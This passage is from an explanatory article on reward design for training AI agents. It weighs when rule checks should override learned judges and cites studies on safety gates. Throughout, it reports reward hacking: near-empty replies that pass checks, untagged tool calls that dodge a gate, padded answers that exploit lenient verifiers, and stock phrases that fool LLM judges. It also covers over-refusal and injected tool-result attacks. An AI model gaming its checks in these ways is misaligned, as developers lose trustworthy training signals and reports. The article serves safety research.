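The particular fixes probably won't transfer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports different exploits in a general model that T-Tech trained for its internal applications. When a code check rewarded instruction following, the model learned to write nearly empty replies that passed. The team then penalized replies that passed the check but that a reward model scored below a typical answer to the same prompt. A reward for exact tool calls taught the model to call a tool in uncertain cases, so the team added examples in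 which no tool was relevant.

Reading failures before changing the training seems more widely useful, although the lessons don't have to go into a reward. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery support agent at the Chinese company Meituan. An external model finds failures in live conversations and separates the agent's mistakes from faulty tools or instructions. For each mistake, it writes a correction at the agent's first wrong decision. A copy of the agent that sees the correction then teaches the original, which doesn't see it. Over five rounds, the share of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. When the team used such corrections for preference optimization instead, the agent learned to hand customers over immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

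T-Tech's results also come from one language, one referral programme and an agent that only gives information. The heaviest single check in its reward has a weight of 0.5, which leaves an answer that fails it with 70% of its reward. If the refund shop penalised missing consent this way, reply C, which was excellent but skipped consent, would still earn 0.67. That is above the group's average of 0.54, so training would reinforce the reply.

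## When should a rule override the learned judge?

A rule overrides the judge when no score from the judge can make up for a violation. The refund shop must decide whether its consent check should override the judge. Suppose the check flags reply C, which the judge scores at 0.95. If the flag is a false alarm, overriding the judge means training discourages good service, but if the flag is right, following the judge means training reinforces an unauthorized refund.

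Let *p* be the probability that a flag marks a real violation. Overriding costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$ on average, where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of punishing a good rollout. Going with the judge costs $p\,c_{\text{violation}}$, where $c_{\text{violation}}$ is the cost of rewarding a violation. The shop should therefore override if

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{violation}}}$$

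If rewarding a violation is as harmful as punishing a good rollout, the threshold is 50%. If it is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the shop should override the judge even if most flags are false alarms.

### How much should the judge's approval count?

The judge's score can change *p* only if it measures whether the customer consented. A high score for friendliness is not evidence of consent.

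Suppose a judge does take consent into account, and 70% of flags are correct before its verdict is considered. The judge passes 20% of real violations and 90% of good rollouts. Out of 100 flagged rollouts, it passes 14 of the 70 violations and 27 of the 30 good ones. Its approval therefore lowers *p* from 70% to 14/41, or 34%, so the shop should accept the judge's verdict if both kinds of error are equally bad.

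After training, the policy may have learned how to get this judge's approval, and the judge now passes 85% of the violations. Approval then lowers *p* only to 69%, so the shop should override the judge, even though the rule and the costs haven't changed. With the 20-to-1 costs, the shop should override the judge in both cases. For approval to bring *p* below 5%, the judge would have to pass fewer than 2% of real violations.

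These numbers are illustrative. Gupta and Joshi cite the closest measured case, a verifier whose catch rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. That drop came from stronger models, not from training against the verifier, so it supports the direction of the effect in the example more than its size.

The reliability of the flags changes too. Suppose the check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant rollouts.

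| Rollouts that break the rule | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 89% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

The shop should keep the override in the last row, although *p* is below even the 5% threshold. Violations are rare partly because the override discourages them, and they would probably return without it. The shop should also improve the check, since nearly all the rollouts the rule now penalizes are good.

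### What an override needs

The formula implies two conditions for letting a rule override the judge. The rule's check should be precise, and a violation should be severe or hard to undo. For example, money sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover, whereas the agent can correct a clumsy apology in its next message. A severe violation can justify a somewhat imprecise check, but false alarms can still teach the agent to avoid customers who consent in writing.

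The shop also can't measure precision from its training logs. Moya and colleagues proved that, in general, you can't tell from such logs which errors a verifier accepts, so someone has to audit a sample.

Once the override is in place, training will move the policy towards whatever the rule doesn't cover, so the rule should state the whole condition that matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a diabetes adviser with five hard rules, one of which forbids recommending insulin when blood glucose is below 80 mg/dL. A program can check this from the glucose reading and the recommendation alone, so a reassuring disclaimer can't change the result.

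The handbook describes how a developer could replace these rules with a learned model that also recognizes new kinds of violation. Keeping both seems better, with the learned model allowed to flag additional violations but never to cancel one that a rule found.

The last condition is that some rollouts must comply with the rule, or the policy has nothing to learn from. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in small text-based environments where the visible reward left out a safety goal. Models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned reward before they came across the safe one, and prompting them to explore didn't fix this. An override wouldn't help a policy like that unless the developer first showed it compliant examples.

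### A judge that overrides itself

Doctor-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions patients and makes a diagnosis, has one of the clearest published overrides. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, had an LLM judge score each of the agent's turns from −5 to +5 on eight dimensions $S_i$, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy. The reward for a turn is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if safety is below 0} \\ -0.75 & \text{otherwise, if reasoning or accuracy is below 0} \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5 \sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

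The weights $w_i$ run from 1 for safety, reasoning and accuracy down to 0.5 for empathy and humility. A turn with the worst possible safety score and perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.68 from the weighted average alone, but the override gives it −1. The lowest reward for a turn that passes all three checks is −0.52, so a turn that fails can't outrank one that passes. But if a developer adds up the rewards for a conversation, two good turns can still make up for a dangerous one.

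To test the override, the team trained a version without it.

| Version | Turns judged unsafe | Emergency referrals score | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With override | 0.8% | 54.4 | 4.39 |
| Without override | 1.8% | 52.7 | 4.19 |

The team describes this as a 125% increase in violations. But the test had 500 cases, so if each case contributed one response, violations rose from four to nine, which chance could easily explain. The result is more useful for showing that the override did not visibly worsen the agent's manner.

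A bigger problem is that the "rule" is a cut-off on the judge's own scores. It keeps good scores from offsetting a bad one, but it can't correct an error in the safety score. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of two physicians (a rank correlation of 0.24). One point of error at the cut-off can turn a reward of 0.84 into −1. The same judge counted the violations in the test, so it may have missed some.

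### Gating tool calls

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses code for much of its override. It multiplies a format check by a check that depends on the type of request, so failing either one sets the whole reward to zero. Any tool call on a malicious request earns nothing, while an ordinary request requires the agent to make a valid call without stopping to ask permission.

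For sensitive requests, such as deleting files, the agent has to ask the user first and then act on the answer. It earns a reward for proceeding after a yes or holding back after a no. Refusing without asking, as in reply D, earns nothing. A shop that handles refunds could use this rule almost unchanged.

The rule against tool calls on malicious requests checked only for the tag that marks a call, so the model learned to attempt calls without the tag. The team then also required a refusal and trained a classifier to recognize one, which made an override originally written in code depend on a learned model.

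After training, both models handled over 97% of the team's own malicious requests correctly, up from 0.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The paper says the models stayed useful, but its results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, contradict this. On the part of the test drawn from real users' requests, the smaller model's score fell from 75.2 to 54.7 and the larger model's from 74.8 to 32.2.

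The larger model also became more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The success rate of attacks on a public benchmark rose from 12.4% to 51.4%, then fell to 3.0% after the team added training for that threat. The team didn't compare the multiplied reward with a weighted sum, so these losses may come from the training data rather than the gate. They are still a good reason to test an agent on ordinary work after adding an override.

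### Checks that pass doubtful cases

A check can err by being too strict or too lenient, and a developer can often choose between the two. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared these errors in a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to name the features that determined the decision. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the true reward and, separately, with several flawed checks. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on the true reward. Where the table shows two scores, the team ran the training twice.

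| Check used as reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any list that includes enough features, however padded | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block answer | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
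| LLM reads which features the answer names | 0.865 |

The checks in the second and third rows are optimistic, meaning they score answers above their true value on average. The model exploited both by listing more and more features. In one run, the padded-list check gave a final score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The check of the answer alone soon passed every rollout and gave no signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

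Random misreading made scores too low on average, and at 15% it did about as much damage as padding, so strict checks can also do harm. But for the same amount of misranking, meaning how often a check prefers the worse of two answers, optimistic checks did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. The size of this ratio is uncertain. On a second set of hardware and software it was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, and padding did much less damage.

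Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a strict check over a lenient one when a developer has to choose. For the consent check, this means not counting "okay" as consent unless the agent has stated the amount. But the model in their task had to answer, whereas the refund agent can avoid a strict check by refusing. So the shop should pair a strict check with an easy way to comply, such as its consent button.

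The last two rows are more reassuring. A check that lacked a rule still ranked most answers correctly and did no clear harm. The LLM also ranked answers well in an audit after the training run, and the model trained with it matched the exact runs. This was a single short run, but it suggests that an audit could help a developer decide whether to let a learned check influence an override.

### When a deduction is enough

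If the shop can express the harm of a violation in quality points, it can deduct *p* times that number from each flagged rollout. If the harm is 1 point and *p* is 34%, the deduction is 0.34, and an excellent reply can partly make up for it. If the harm is 20 points, the deduction is 6.8, which no quality score between 0 and 1 can offset. At that point the shop might as well use a hard gate, which also avoids the side effects of an oversized penalty in GRPO.

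A soft penalty therefore suits rules whose violations do about as much harm as a false alarm, such as a limit on reply length. It also suits imprecise checks and rules that allow reasonable exceptions. The bank's support agent used a soft gate for such rules, many of them about what an answer should mention.

Letting the judge cancel a flag makes sense when the rule makes many false alarms, a mistaken pass does little harm, and the judge is hard to exploit. Answer matching in mathematics often meets the first two conditions. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, so *p* was 61.5%. In another study they cite, an LLM verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and 83.8% of correct ones. Together, these figures suggest that the LLM's approval lowers *p* to roughly 39%. If a mistaken pass and a mistaken rejection are equally harmful, the developer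 should accept the LLM's correction.

That stops being true once the LLM accepts more than 52% of wrong answers. Training can push a judge past that point, as happened with the earlier rule-then-model verifier when its policy learned to submit gibberish. Some judges exceed it as soon as a policy finds the right trick. Single symbols or stock opening phrases got Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

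Consulting a model only after a rule rejects an answer can also be quick. One method in the survey, TinyV, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. The paper doesn't report how often TinyV passed wrong answers, though, and the method's safety depends on that rate.

### The case against overrides

The most serious objection is refusal, because an agent that habitually refuses everyone may be hard to retrain. If it serves one customer in a thousand, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts include a served customer to compare with the refusals. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes this failure in models that can decline to answer and are penalized for errors. The KL penalty, which should counteract this, can also weaken.

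An override doesn't have to push a model towards refusing if it also covers unnecessary refusals. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as harmless or as a particular kind of attack and commits to answering or refusing. A safe answer earns 2 points if the plan is right but loses 0.5 if the plan is wrong, so a lucky refusal based on the wrong label doesn't get a large reward.

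| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Plan and answer in a weighted sum | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Answer's reward depends on the plan | 11.6% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that a gate doesn't have to make an agent refuse too much, but it doesn't isolate the gate's effect. The gated version adds its points on top of a weighted sum, so safety also carries more weight. Oddly, the gate scores an unsafe answer with a wrong plan at 0, higher than a safe answer with a wrong plan. The other terms presumably make up for this, but a developer who copied the gate alone would reward the unsafe answer over the safe one.

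*Safety as a Budget* (2026) deals with refusals more directly by setting two limits in training, one on helping with harmful requests and one on refusing harmless ones. The scorer judges only what the response does, not whether the request was harmful, because models tend to treat harmless requests as suspicious. The refund shop could similarly set a maximum refusal rate for valid complaints, and could check that rate with code if it labelled the training complaints in advance.

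Overrides also make an agent rigid. A customer in hospital may ask a relative to arrange the refund, and the consent rule doesn't provide for relatives. The judge might handle this case better, but if it decides what counts as an exception, a policy can learn to make any case look exceptional. It is safer to write common exceptions into the rule and have the agent pass rare ones to a person. Some customers will wait longer, and the shop has to include that delay in $c_{\text{false}}$.

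Another objection is that a hard gate gives no signal when every rollout fails. *What Broke & Why* recommends a smooth gate for this reason. It multiplies the bonuses for good behaviour by a factor that rises gradually with correctness, and warns that even this can leave nothing to learn from on very hard tasks. Two direct comparisons nevertheless favour hard gates:

- In *H²R* (2026), a mathematics model earned credit for good intermediate steps. It solved 45.65% of problems when a wrong final answer cancelled that credit, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 problems out of 46, so the differences may be very small.
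- In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), a model learned to write programs that solve planning problems. Replacing the hard gate on infeasible solutions with a deduction of 0.15 per violation lowered the average pass rate over three runs.

In both experiments the model evidently passed the gate often enough to learn, so the results don't show that a hard gate would work for an agent that almost never obtains consent.

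The last objection is that an override makes loopholes more valuable, because no judge can mark down a rollout that gets past the rule. Sha and colleagues' missing tag is one such loophole. *RUBAS* (2026), on training safer agents, guards against another by deducting 0.6 when an agent writes no reasoning, since leaving it out was a possible shortcut to satisfying the safety rules. This is a reason to keep the judge's score for rollouts that pass the rule, and to test the rule for gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a way to find gaps by generating many outputs and looking for ones that the verifier accepts but a stricter version rejects. Repairs can then work well. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

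### Blocking the action instead

An override in the reward changes only how likely the agent is to break the rule. If training reduces violations to 0.1% of refunds, a shop that issues 100,000 refunds will still issue about 100 without consent. A program that checks the log before each refund call can block every violation it recognizes, whatever the agent has learned.

The same formula applies to blocking, but mistakes have different consequences. A mistaken block may only mean asking the customer again. If that does 1/200 as much harm as an unauthorized refund, the shop should block whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 0.5%. A check that raises too many false alarms for training can therefore still be good enough for blocking.

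Blocking works only if the program can recognize the violation before the action, so it can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must follow every refund. Blocking too broadly can also make an agent useless. Sha and colleagues compared their trained models with a defence called Prompt Guard. With the 14-billion-parameter model, Prompt Guard stopped nearly all the attacks hidden in tool results, but the score on their test of ordinary tasks fell from 75.0 to 4.3.

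A shop can also block forbidden calls during training. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reviews methods that replace a forbidden action, change it to a permitted one or remove it from the agent's options, and notes that the policy can keep learning while they are active. But if the forbidden call is never available, or fails without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop preferring it, and violations may return if the block fails. The shop should therefore penalize the attempt as well as block the call.

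*AUDITPLAN* describes a similar combination for text, in which a program can compare the finished answer with the model's plan and substitute a standard refusal if the model planned to refuse but started to comply. Jampani and colleagues present this as a backup for rare failures, not a replacement for training.

### When rules conflict

Suppose the shop also requires the agent to settle every complaint on the same day, and a customer doesn't reply to the request for consent. The agent must either refund without consent or leave the complaint open. If both rules are hard gates, both choices earn zero reward, so training doesn't favor either one.

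Doctor-R1's tiers solve this problem. If refunding without consent earns −1 and missing the deadline earns −0.75, the agent learns to leave the complaint open. The shop could also use deductions, but each one has to be larger than the maximum quality score plus all lower-priority deductions. With quality between 0 and 1, deductions of 1.1 for the deadline and 2.2 for consent would work. An excellent reply without consent would earn −1.2, which is less than the −1.1 for the worst possible reply that only missed the deadline.

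Strict priority can be too rigid when the higher rule is a matter of degree. If faster service always came before politeness, the agent would be rude whenever that saved a second. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work that accepts up to a specified loss on the higher goal to improve the lower one, and lets the order depend on the situation. It also notes that some algorithms for ranked goals provably converge but don't guarantee safe behaviour during learning.

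Current models don't reliably follow rules, even when their instructions rank them. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded simulated portfolios at live market prices for about 30 days. Their instructions ranked two levels of hard limits above a set of preferences, and a program checked the trades. GPT-5.4 passed only 68% of the hard-rule checks. A reward based on returns alone would have scored it almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 (5.74% against 5.77%), although DeepSeek scored much higher for following the rules (0.85 against 0.63).

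A program could check which rules an agent broke, but Zhao and colleagues used an LLM judge to assess whether the agent had recognized a conflict and resolved it in the right order. The shop can avoid relying on a judge for conflicts it foresees by writing the priority into the lower rule. That rule would then require the agent to settle every complaint on the same day unless it is still waiting for consent. An agent that waits for consent would break neither rule, and a program can check both.
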